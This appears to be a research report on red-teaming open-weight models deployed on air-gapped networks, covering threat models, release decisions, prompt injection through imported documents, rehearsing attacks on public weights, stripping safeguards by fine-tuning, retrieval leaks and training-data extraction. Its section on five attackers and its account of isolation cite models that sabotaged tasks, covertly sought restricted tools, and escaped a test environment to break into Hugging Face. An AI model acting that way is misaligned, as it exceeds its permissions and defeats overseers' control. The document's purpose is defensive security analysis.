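# Red-teaming open-weight models for air-gapped deployment: threat models and release criteria

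## Open-weight models on isolated networks

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access over a network. The difference matters to armed forces, intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure because a downloaded model can run on computers with no outside connection. Both the developer who publishes an open-weight model and the organisation that installs it have reason to red-team it first, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses.

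*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), from the US defence research centre MIT Lincoln Laboratory, sets out the usual case for isolation. A cloud provider can see every query its customers send, proprietary source code from Samsung leaked through ChatGPT, and data-protection law can make it risky to rely on a foreign company for decision support. The paper also lists prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a model reads, among the dangers of cloud models. This argument is weaker, because a model on an isolated network still reads documents from outside.

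### What a download contains

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by a series of large matrices, and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are mostly the entries in those matrices. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, moves it slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. The set of directions is called the gradient. Anyone who has the weights can also compute gradients and use them to improve the model or search for its weak points.

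Developers who release a model's weights seldom release its training data, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source", the term officials and vendors often prefer. The recipient can run the model and measure its behavior but cannot inspect the data it was trained on.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples that the new owner chooses. An agency might use several thousand of its own reports to teach a model its vocabulary and formats. The same procedure with different examples teaches a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

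An adapter gets a similar result with much less computing. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common type, the original matrix W stays fixed, and training produces two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to W: W′ = W + BA. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072, under one per cent as many. An adapter is therefore a small file that an administrator can swap in or out within seconds, and it can change how the whole model behaves.

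In its simplest form, quantization needs no example data. A program splits the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block and rounds every weight to the nearest of a few permitted values. Going from 16 bits per weight to four leaves 16 possible values and shrinks a one-trillion-parameter model from about 2 terabytes to roughly 500 gigabytes. An isolated site cannot rent extra processors for a busy week, so a reduction this large often determines which model it can run. Each rounding error is small, but the quantized model's weights differ from those the developer tested.

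In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer's risk analysis covers the whole range of variants that others could make from the published file, including by merging it with other models or editing individual weights. Copies spread fast, and nobody can recall them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions. The file that an agency downloads may therefore have come from someone other than the developer whose name is on it.

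### What counts as an air gap

The Committee on National Security Systems, which maintains the US government's glossary of security terms, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data crosses "only manually, under human control" (CNSS, 2015). An older sense, which also puts a person at the boundary, survives in the *logical perimeter* entry that NIST, the US standards agency, took from the same glossary. In that entry, an air gap is the place where a responsible person reviews output before it leaves.

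In somewhat wider common usage, a system is air-gapped if no ordinary network path connects it to outside networks and data crosses on controlled media, such as checked disks, or through one-way links, devices that pass data in only one direction. An automated one-way link does not meet the strict CNSS definition, but it still leaves an outsider no channel for replies. The isolated network is often called an enclave.

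A private network behind a firewall is physically connected to the outside, and software rules control which traffic may pass, so it is not air-gapped in either sense. Amazon Web Services sells this arrangement as a virtual private cloud, which AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes as a "logically isolated" section of the cloud where the customer configures the routes and gateways. A mistake in those settings can open an unintended path. In *What is an air gap?*, IBM nevertheless extends the term to "logical" and "cloud" air gaps, while acknowledging that they are less secure than physical ones but easier to keep up to date.

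It is harder to say whether classified cloud regions count as isolated. The Pentagon grades cloud services by Impact Level, according to the sensitivity of the data and the harm a breach would do, and its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes the requirements. Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), Impact Level 6 covers information up to Secret. The provider must dedicate separate infrastructure to it, and users connect through SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret traffic, or other approved circuits. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes the result as a "closed self-contained environment" that connects only to SIPRNet. The minimum requirement allows different agencies' systems to be separated only by software. Such a region has no direct connection to the internet, but it is a node on a large network with many users, and an intruder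 or disloyal employee elsewhere on SIPRNet has far fewer barriers to get past than someone outside the network.

Vendors still call these regions air-gapped. AWS called its Secret Region "an air-gapped cloud" in a post on its public-sector blog announcing a marketplace there with 170 products from 30 software suppliers. AWS also runs Diode, a service that customers can use through a programming interface to move data into its classified regions. AWS calls Diode a cross-domain solution, its term for a controlled transfer between networks with different access rules. For someone assessing a model, the label matters less than knowing everything that crosses the boundary, in which direction, and who or what checks it.

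Even less is public about Impact Level 7. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025), its public guidance for agencies that use cloud services, excludes missions above Secret, so outsiders cannot look up what isolation the level requires.

### Deployments and tests in 2026

On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense, also called the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists NVIDIA, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection, a US start-up that develops open-weight models. The others are SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement does not mention air gaps, and the public rules for Level 6 suggest networked classified systems rather than standalone machines. The announcement also does not show that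 all eight companies' systems were already running. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear which of them had full authorisation.

Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said it chose its suppliers to avoid depending on a single one. The department had been in dispute with Anthropic, whose models were once the only ones from its original group of AI partners in classified use. Michael described "open source" models as a new effort alongside proprietary ones. Such models are attractive because a supplier that ends its service cannot take back weights the customer already holds.

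An agency that installs downloaded weights on its own machines gives up the protections a vendor can provide with a hosted model, unless it builds substitutes. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified work, it kept control of those protections. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which the company runs and updates its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses) and keeps security-cleared staff involved.

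A clearer case of air-gapped use came in June 2026, when the software company Palantir announced a product for US government agencies based on Nemotron. According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can run customised versions on their own infrastructure, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. NVIDIA defines air-gapped environments as "completely isolated from unsecured networks", which could still allow connections to other secure networks. The post is a vendor's account of a new product, and it does not name any agency that had the system in operation or report results from any attack on the models.

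European bodies have been testing models without committing to use them. Citing an October 2026 Politico report, Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, in a study that also covers American and European systems. The centre did not ask the developers for any special access or licence, and the Commission does not plan to use the Chinese models in its daily work. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple of Chinese models. The centre's secure computers may or may not be air-gapped, and one Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of its tests. In July, the Commission gave the two bodies a more relevant project, which is to build a secure platform for testing AI in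 cybersecurity. Stanciuc reports that energy, finance and health organisations will be able to try AI tools there on mock networks.

### Red-teaming and the safeguards it tests

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as a defined adversary would. The tester begins with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and what resources they have. Someone with an ordinary user account can only type prompts and upload files, whereas an administrator may be able to replace the weights. The tester then attacks within those limits and counts how many attempts reach their goal. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) treats red-teaming as a recurring exercise, especially after structural changes to an application. In an enclave, a new adapter or a newly quantized copy is reason enough to test again.

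Red-teaming usually produces an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test cases in which the attack works. These two shares can differ greatly. Suppose a single attempt to extract a forbidden answer works 2 per cent of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A tester could report either figure for the same model and attack.

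Grading errors also distort measured attack success rates. If an automated grader catches 90 per cent of real successes but also flags 5 per cent of harmless answers, a true success rate of 2 per cent is measured as 0.90 × 2 + 0.05 × 98, or 6.7 per cent. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of low validity. An operator choosing between two models should therefore ask for the threat model, the number of attempts and the grading rule before looking at the success rates.

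What a successful attack shows also depends on which safeguard failed. Model-level safeguards are part of the weights, and the most familiar is a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. System-level safeguards are outside the weights and include input filters, access rules and logs. A developer can publish filters along with a model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* rates them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

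Safeguards in the weights are not much more durable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that attackers can fine-tune a model for a harmful purpose or undo its earlier safety training. Highly motivated attackers are the main worry, because most users lack the skill or incentive to do this. Developers have tried to make weights resist such tampering, but fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo these protections, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

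*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a likely explanation from Jain and colleagues: fine-tuning tends to lay a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath, so a little more training brings them back. Removing harmful topics from the data before the main training seems to hold up better, but enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A success rate is therefore a poor measure against an attacker who can train the model, since it will approach 100 per cent as the amount of training grows. Measuring the examples, computing and skill the attacker needs to succeed is more informative.

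Most people inside an enclave reach the model only through software that the operator controls, and they cannot switch off a filter or an access rule. The operator, unlike the developer, can therefore rely on system-level safeguards, as long as the few people with direct access to the weights and servers are trustworthy.

### Two decisions called "release"

Developers use "release" to mean publishing a model's weights, while IT departments use it to mean letting staff use the model. The first is a publication decision, which the developer makes and which concerns the public at large. The second is an acceptance decision, in which an operator decides whether to admit a particular model in a particular configuration to an enclave.

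| | Publication decision | Acceptance decision |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The weights and every variant that others could make from them | One file at one precision, with its adapters, serving software and permissions |
| Attackers | Anyone who downloads the model | People, files and data that can reach the enclave |
| Useful safeguards | Mostly those in the weights, or knowledge left out of them | Those in the weights, plus the operator's own filters, access rules and logs |
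| Reversal | Nobody can recall the copies | The operator can remove the model |

A model may be acceptable for an isolated network but not for public release, or the reverse. If a little fine-tuning would turn a model into a competent assistant for making a biological weapon, that is a strong reason not to publish it, but it may matter less in a closed laboratory whose cleared staff already have the knowledge. A small model with no dangerous skills might be harmless to publish but still a bad choice for an isolated network if it obeys instructions hidden in documents and has permission to alter records.

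US defence practice already has a version of the operator's step. DISA describes a two-stage authorisation for cloud services. The department first assesses a service and grants it a provisional authorisation, and then an official acting for the organisation that will use it must accept the risk to that organisation's information. CNSS describes this as a decision to "explicitly accept the residual risk". These rules cover cloud services, not model files on an agency's own hardware, and no public body gives downloaded weights a similar provisional authorisation. Under DISA's principles, a software service built on an authorised cloud still needs its own assessment. By the same reasoning, an enclave's approval to hold secrets does not cover a model installed there later.

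## What an air gap changes in the threat model

An enclave's existing approval is based on assumptions about who might attack it and how. Adding a language model invalidates some of those assumptions because the model processes whatever text staff import. If the model runs as an agent, with software turning its output into actions such as searching files or editing records, a malicious instruction in a document can lead to a database change. The air gap still keeps out many of the people who attack public chatbots.

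### Five attackers

Any threat model lists each attacker's goal, access and budget, which includes money, attempts, time and the risk of discovery. A threat model for an enclave should also list what each attacker knows about the system and how they could get results out. The way out matters more in an enclave than elsewhere, because a spy who finds a secret document but cannot carry its contents away has gained very little.

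| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider whose documents staff import | Mislead analysts or misdirect an agent | Text and files that cross the boundary | Often the public base model, rarely the local settings | Unlimited rehearsal, few deliveries | None without an accomplice; effects may show outside |
| Supplier who handled the model before delivery | Plant a flaw or a bias | Weights, adapters or software, until handover | Everything about the product, little about its later use | Large before delivery, nothing until the next update | As for the outsider, plus service visits |
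| Ordinary user | See material above their clearance, or get forbidden help | Prompts, uploads and answers | Whatever daily use reveals | Many attempts, under their own name | Memory, notes, printouts |
| Administrator who can change the model | Sabotage, theft or concealment | Weights, filters, permissions and perhaps logs | Nearly complete | Small needs, and plenty of time | Approved media, or devices smuggled in |
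| The model, acting wrongly as an agent | None intended by its operator; sometimes a plain mistake | Every tool and file the operator has opened to it | Whatever it can read | As many steps as the software allows | Files, messages and reports that people carry out |

Attackers can combine these positions. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes "collusive threats", in which an insider works with someone outside. An outsider who recruits one ordinary user gains a way to query the model and a person to carry the answers out. CISA also counts contractors and vendors with some access as third-party threats. The technician who installs the servers may therefore be both a supplier and, temporarily, an administrator.

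Insiders can be a threat without meaning any harm. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's definition covers a person who uses authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to damage national security, which includes an analyst who imports a booby-trapped report in good faith.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) quote that definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* and argue that it should cover AI models too. On their account, an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage. Models on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks already have such access. In research settings, models have also sabotaged tasks and covertly tried to reach restricted tools, though Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in contrived tests might not recur in deployment.

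The resulting risk differs in some ways from the risk that human staff pose, so the memo goes too far in calling the two "functionally indistinguishable". A model cannot physically carry a disk out of the building, and an operator can restore a known copy overnight. The memo also lists the risk of a model copying its own weights to the outside, which matters less when the base weights are already public. But background checks do not work on a model, and a flaw in one copy is present in all of them.

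Official insider programmes offer operators little help with this last attacker. CISA updated its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026, and press accounts of the new AI material differ. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guide warns that privileged insiders could poison training data or alter a model's parameters. Infosecurity Magazine describes the material more narrowly, as covering AI used to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) supports the narrower reading and adds that the guide does not address AI systems as insiders.

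The rules for contractors are also written for people. A letter from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) requires cleared companies to gather and report insider-threat indicators, including anything that could affect an employee's eligibility for classified access. A model holds no clearance, so the operator has to decide what behaviour would justify revoking the model's permissions.

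### What isolation removes

The clearest gain from an air gap is that it ends anonymous remote queries. Anyone with an account on a public chatbot can try a prompt, read the refusal, reword the prompt and try again. Some automated attacks do the same, using a second language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls this black-box access, where the attacker sees the answers but not the weights. An air gap reduces an outsider to what the paper calls no-box access, with no feedback from the target.

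Isolation also blocks the direct route for sending stolen data out. On a connected network, an instruction hidden in a web page might make an agent send files to an address the attacker controls, but a request from inside an enclave cannot reach that address. MLNavigator's *Offline AI Deployment Changes the Threat Model, Not the Need for Discipline* (2026), a briefing from a small private research group, lists other problems that isolation removes, including misconfigured cloud storage and the licence checks and usage reports that software sends to its makers.

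The briefing also states that remote exploitation disappears because no outsider can reach the model's network interface. That holds for attackers outside the boundary, but an enclave with several hundred users still has an internal network, and malicious code that arrives on a disk can send requests across it. Intruders often avoid detection by using legitimate tools already on a machine. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, predicts that they will start using locally installed language models in the same way. A capable model on the local network would be especially useful to an intruder who cannot contact outside systems for help.

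An air gap is among the strongest measures against a misbehaving agent because it works even if nobody notices the misbehaviour. Ordinary network restrictions failed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that four services were compromised. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts think tests of the most capable models may now need fully isolated environments. In an operational enclave, however, the air gap confines the agent to the network that holds the records the operator most wants to protect.

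### What still gets in

Documents, software and model files still have to cross an air gap, and so do the people who work behind it. An intelligence agency, for example, would soon run out of new material to analyse if it imported nothing.

NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) covers the disks and USB drives that usually carry the files. It is for industrial control networks, but the transfer problem is much the same. It recommends that an organisation use only media it owns, treat all others as untrusted, and authorise particular people for particular purposes. Staff should scan each device before and after use, write-protect it when the receiving machine only needs to read, and reformat it before using it on different equipment. They should also log the user, the device's serial number and the time. For files in transit, NIST recommends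 comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file.

These steps vary in value when the receiving system runs a language model. Write protection is very useful because it stops an inbound disk from carrying secrets back out. Malware scanning catches hostile programs but would not normally flag an ordinary English sentence that tells a model to leave a certain company out of its summaries. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the supplier sent, but the hash will still match if the supplier tampered with the model before sending it. Logs let investigators work out which import an attack came from and what else arrived on the same disk, but they do not prevent the attack.

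Secrets can also leak between people inside the enclave. Many systems use retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the model's prompt. In Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions gives the example of a search that ignores clearances. An analyst may then receive a summary of a document they have no right to read. The analyst never sees the original and may not realise anything went wrong. Wilcom recommends tagging every document, and every fragment in the search index, with its classification and access list. A red team can test this by using a low-clearance account to ask questions whose answers exist only in restricted files.

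### From theft to sabotage

An air gap protects unequally against the three kinds of harm that security specialists distinguish, which are loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), loss of integrity (someone corrupts data or behaviour) and loss of availability (the system stops working). *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, classifies threats the same way.

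Let *p* be the probability that hostile content enters the enclave and has its intended effect on the model, and *q* the probability that stolen data then gets out. Theft needs both and succeeds with probability *pq*, while sabotage needs only *p*. If *p* is 10 per cent, and *q* is 80 per cent on a connected network and 1 per cent in an enclave, isolation cuts the chance of theft from 8 per cent to 0.1 per cent but leaves the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and careful import checks would lower *p* as well, but the example shows why an outsider with one chance to get a document inside would do better to try to corrupt the work than to steal it.

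False analysis is probably the most attractive form of attack. Suppose a planted passage causes a model to omit one shipyard whenever it summarises reports on naval construction. The attacker benefits as soon as a commander relies on the summary, without needing any data sent back. The omission also looks like an ordinary model error, so the agency may never suspect an attack.

Flawed code is different because it can reopen a route out of the enclave. Programmers there may use the model to write software that their organisation later installs on connected systems, where the attacker could exploit any weakness in it months after the original document crossed the gap. An agent with write access could also directly alter maintenance records or delete files, or tie up processors with endless tasks at a site that cannot rent more.

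Without feedback, the attacker cannot tell whether the sabotage succeeded, so they will favour effects that are visible outside, such as a delayed shipment, or that are worth attempting even if nobody can confirm them. A test for an enclave should therefore measure how often an attack changes a conclusion, a record or a piece of code without the user noticing, as well as counting forbidden answers.

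### An exact copy outside the gap

A company that keeps its model closed guards the weights. RAND, a US research organisation, calls them the "crown jewels" in a report on securing them, because a thief would gain a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so an operator who installs the model must assume that a serious adversary has them too.

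An attacker may find it easy to learn which model file to download. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) names Nemotron as the family of models on offer, as did the companies. A job advertisement or a conference talk could reveal as much about another system. The attacker then runs the model on their own hardware, builds a rough imitation of the enclave's setup and looks for text that produces the desired behaviour. Because they have the weights, they can mount white-box attacks, which use the model's gradients to find changes to the text that make that behaviour more likely. They can also test the best candidates inside many different documents and discard any that work only sometimes.

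Suppose one candidate attack prompt in 5,000 works. Finding it through a hosted service would take thousands of strange queries, and the provider might well notice and close the account. An attacker with a private copy of the model can run the same search where the operator can't see it, then send the enclave only the prompt that worked. An air gap therefore stops attackers from querying the deployed model but not from preparing attacks on a copy, and an operator who counts "no outside access" as protection against sophisticated attacks on the model has misjudged the risk.

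The attacker's copy is certain to match the deployed system only in its published weights. The attacker usually does not know the operator's standing instructions to the model, which documents the search software will place beside the attacker's own, what filters are present or which tools an agent can use. Each difference between the copy and the deployed system lowers the chance that a rehearsed attack will work. Some of these details are easy to keep secret, but others, such as the usual format of an agency's reports, are familiar to thousands of former employees.

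Local fine-tuning makes a bigger difference because it changes the weights. In tests by Tan and colleagues on tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a standard attack succeeded 47.4 per cent of the time with full access to the tuned model and 24.4 per cent when developed using only the public base model. A better attack, also developed without access to the tuned model, succeeded 69.6 per cent of the time, and adapters and four-bit quantization gave little protection against it. These were small, older models, and the attacks sought harmful answers to direct requests, so the figures do not carry over to hidden instructions in documents. The results still make it unwise to treat fine-tuning as a defence in itself.

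An attacker can make up for some of what they lose by delivering documents repeatedly. If a quarter of prepared documents still work after fine-tuning, ten independent ones give a roughly 94 per cent chance that at least one works. In practice, failures are likely to be correlated, so the true figure is lower.

The attacker can also reuse the same preparation against several targets. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), a study of models that interpret brain-wave recordings, shows that attacks prepared on a public base model can carry over to private models built on it, and describes this as a risk shared by every system with the same base. If five agencies each tune the same open-weight model, an attack prepared on that model may work against all five.

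Operators can make fine-tuning a stronger defence against attacks prepared on the public base model. *TransferBreaker* (2026), which concerns speech recognition, has defenders generate such attacks themselves and include them in the tuning data. This worked substantially better than standard adversarial fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues secretly rearranged the base model's weights before tuning, without changing its answers, and cut the success rate of their own best attack on the Llama 2 versions from 69.6 to 18.2 per cent. Someone who obtained the protected weights might be able to undo the rearrangement, so an operator who relies on such a method should keep the tuned weights secret, even though the base model is public.

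Defenders benefit from public weights too. The operator's red team can rehearse on a copy outside the enclave, where computing is cheaper and mistakes do less harm, and independent researchers can find flaws that the operator would have missed. When researchers publish a flaw, though, attackers can read about it the same day.

### What isolation makes worse

A company that hosts a model for many customers can spot a new attack on one of them and protect the rest. It can't see attacks on a model behind an air gap. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Anthropic's Claude is a closed model, and the company had a contract with the Pentagon, whereas the developer of an open-weight model may not even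 know that an agency uses it.

The operator has to replace this monitoring with its own. Wilcom proposes logging who asked each question, which model answered, what data the software retrieved and which filters it applied. Cleared staff then have to read the logs, and they will see only attacks on their own enclave.

Updates also take longer. On a cloud service, switching to a newer model may only require changing one line in a settings file. In an isolated network, the new version needs a signed release, a fresh security review and a record of everyone who handled it, according to a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026). The weights, which are 10 to 400 gigabytes according to the post, travel on encrypted media or through a one-way link. The tests may also need rebuilding, since many evaluation programs send answers to a hosted model for grading.

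How long an update takes to reach an air-gapped site varies, and public figures are scarce. In February 2026, Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* cited sources who said that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, it could be three months or longer before the military again had as powerful a tool on its classified networks. That estimate is for changing suppliers, and a routine patch should be quicker. Even so, at a site that updates every 90 days, a fix that becomes available at a random time waits an average of 45 days for the next transfer. Wilcom describes a similar "parity gap", in which air-gapped government cloud regions receive new AI services and their security improvements later than commercial regions do.

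Attackers can get an exact copy of an open-weight model and test a newly published technique on it within hours. Because updates reach the enclave late, attackers can also be fairly confident that it still runs the vulnerable version.

Few outsiders will hear about an incident at an air-gapped site. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes ten practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued in October 2026 for handling rogue AI agents, from preparation through to reporting. The practices are voluntary, and secrecy rules would limit what a classified site could share even if it followed them. Two agencies could suffer the same attack on the same model without either learning of the other's case.

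Slow detection is already a problem with human insiders. Security Today reports that research cited by CISA puts the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. That figure covers organisations in general and does not separate out AI incidents. A model that gives slightly wrong summaries could plausibly go unnoticed for longer, because no files go missing.

### The Lincoln Laboratory case for isolation

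*Securing Intelligence*, a report by Viggh and Tsagaratos sponsored by the US Department of the Air Force's AI accelerator, makes the usual case for air gaps. Some of its arguments hold up better than others against the routes an air gap leaves open.

With an air gap, a cloud provider cannot read queries or train a future model on them, because they never reach it. The Samsung case supports this point, but it began with employees who put source code where it did not belong. In an enclave, the same carelessness would expose the code to colleagues rather than to an outside company, which is a much smaller loss unless the colleagues' clearances differ or one of them works for a competitor. Keeping data in-house also addresses concerns about foreign providers and data-protection law, but it leaves open who inside the organisation may see personal information.

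Isolation helps less against prompt injection. It keeps an injected instruction from sending data directly to an outside server, but the instruction can still corrupt an answer. Because the weights are public, the attacker can also test the instruction on their own copy of the model first. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies personnel-security thinking to AI, warns that outside adversaries may subvert an organisation's AI systems and turn them into harmful insiders. One way to do this across an air gap is to plant instructions in a document that the organisation imports.

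Viggh and Tsagaratos also worry about hidden biases that could influence reports or executive decisions. Training puts such biases in the weights, so they arrive with the model file. Local control gives the operator a fixed version to examine for as long as it likes, whereas a cloud provider may change its model between tests. But an agency that finds a bias must correct it locally or wait for the developer's next release.

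Operational independence is the strongest argument for air-gapped open-weight models, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. In a March 2026 court filing, the US government argued that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter its model's behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations", according to an AFP report in The News. Anthropic denied in its own filing that it had any kill switch, contradicting the claim about deployed models. That concern hardly arises with downloaded weights on an isolated network, because the supplier has no connection through which to change anything. The government's worry about changes made before operations begin still applies to every file the operator accepts.

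The comparison with an ordinary cloud service also omits an intermediate option, a vendor-run model for classified work, such as the one OpenAI agreed to supply. An agency that does not trust the vendor to keep the service running will prefer downloaded weights, but will then need its own staff to detect attacks on the model and repair it.

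## Insiders who misuse, leak from or alter the model

The harm an insider can do depends largely on their access. An ordinary user can only send prompts, but if the agency has fine-tuned the model on its own files, those prompts may lead the model to reproduce parts of them. An administrator who can modify the weights, an adapter or the system prompt can change the answers everyone else gets.

### What a user can get with prompts alone

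An access rule checks a person's identity against a list and gives the same result every time, whereas training only makes a refusal likely for certain kinds of request. The model has no reliable way to verify who is entitled to an answer, so an analyst on the case and a curious colleague get the same treatment. Software can state the user's clearance in the prompt, but that statement is only more text, which the user's next message may contradict.

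Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work, so some operators remove them on purpose. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions from US Army veterans to 31 public models. The models answered between 1.5 and 66.7 per cent of them. The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so the figures overstate how often refusals interrupt ordinary work. Even so, an enclave may well run a model with few refusals left, so an operator can't rely on them to protect restricted files.

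Restricted files usually reach the model through retrieval, in which search software picks the passages closest in meaning to the question. This search does not enforce need to know, the rule that even a cleared person may see only what their job requires. Sorting documents by classification level is not enough either, because two analysts with the same Secret clearance may work with different informants.

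*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) reports experiments in which a search that ignored permissions put forbidden items into 82 per cent of 100,000 prompts, while searches limited to permitted items put none into 200,000 prompts. The limited searches also found more of the material the user was allowed to see, probably because forbidden items no longer took up places in the results.

The timing of the permission check also matters. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of defences for retrieval systems, cites a test in which software fetched passages first and checked permissions afterwards. Unauthorised text still got through in 86.1 per cent of basic queries. The survey also cites a test in which permission rules inside the database cut leakage between customers from 0.2 per cent to zero over 1,000 queries. But a later check can also work. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*,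 a filter that ran after the search but before the model received any text let nothing through. Ordinary software has to remove forbidden passages before the model reads them because, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, permission rules have little control over what a model writes once the text is in its prompt.

Some designs use a language model to control access. *ARBITER* (2025) describes one that made the right decision 85 per cent of the time on synthetic roles and a test set of documents. An error rate of about one in seven would be unacceptable for classified files.

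Database rules are more dependable, but they rely on accurate document labels. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some retrieval defences remain vulnerable when 5 to 10 per cent of labels are wrong, and an agency with decades of paperwork may have mislabelled at least that share. In Federal News Network, Wilcom favours one index with strong filtering over a separate index for each level, since separate indexes duplicate data and lose context. However, a bug in one filter exposes less when the indexes are separate.

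Permissions also have to cover everyone who will read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, give the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob. If the software retrieves everything Alice may read, the draft can include information Bob isn't allowed to see. These Microsoft researchers would let the assistant use only documents that both people may see. The same problem arises when a model in an enclave drafts briefings for allied forces. Even with this rule, a summary of 20 harmless reports can be more sensitive than any of them, so a person has to judge whether it is safe to send.

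A red team can test for leaks by asking about restricted files from low-clearance accounts. Leaks are easier to spot if the team first plants a document containing a unique invented phrase in each restricted collection. The team should read the prompts that the software assembles as well as the answers. If a restricted passage appears in the prompt, the system has failed, even if the model does not repeat it. The team should run the test again after revoking a user's access, after mislabelling a known share of the planted documents, and with the answer going to someone who has lower clearance than the person asking.

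### Extracting secrets from a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the text in the training set. If a phrase appears in thousands of reports, the model learns it as part of the house style. A phone number follows no pattern, so the model can predict its digits only by storing them, which researchers call memorisation. With enough repetition, each correct digit becomes the most likely next piece of text, and a user who types the words that came before the number gets it back. Recovering training data this way is called extraction.

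Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how much repetition this takes. They hid 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters. Each secret appeared one to 50 times. Their attacker could only send queries, but knew the words that preceded each secret.

Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16.4 per cent of the secrets that appeared five times in its training data, 64.4 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 94.7 per cent of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 2B leaked 88.1 per cent at ten repetitions, while Gemma 3 1B leaked almost nothing at ten and 61.7 per cent at 50. To rule out the possibility that some secrets were easier to learn than others, the researchers also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at different frequencies. It leaked none after one appearance,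 36 per cent after five and 98 per cent after 50.

These numbers are not a reliable estimate of an agency's own leak rate. The models were small, and part of their training was to list personal details found in a text, which probably made leaks more likely. Each secret was also repeated in exactly the same words, whereas real reports mention the same address or informant in many different sentences. On the other hand, the attacker was fairly weak and sampled at most ten answers per secret.

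The researchers tried two protections. The first, gradient clipping, caps how far any one example can move the weights. It delayed leaks from Llama, but the researchers could still extract every secret that appeared 50 times. In Gemma 3, clipping raised extraction at 50 repetitions from 61.7 to 83.3 per cent.

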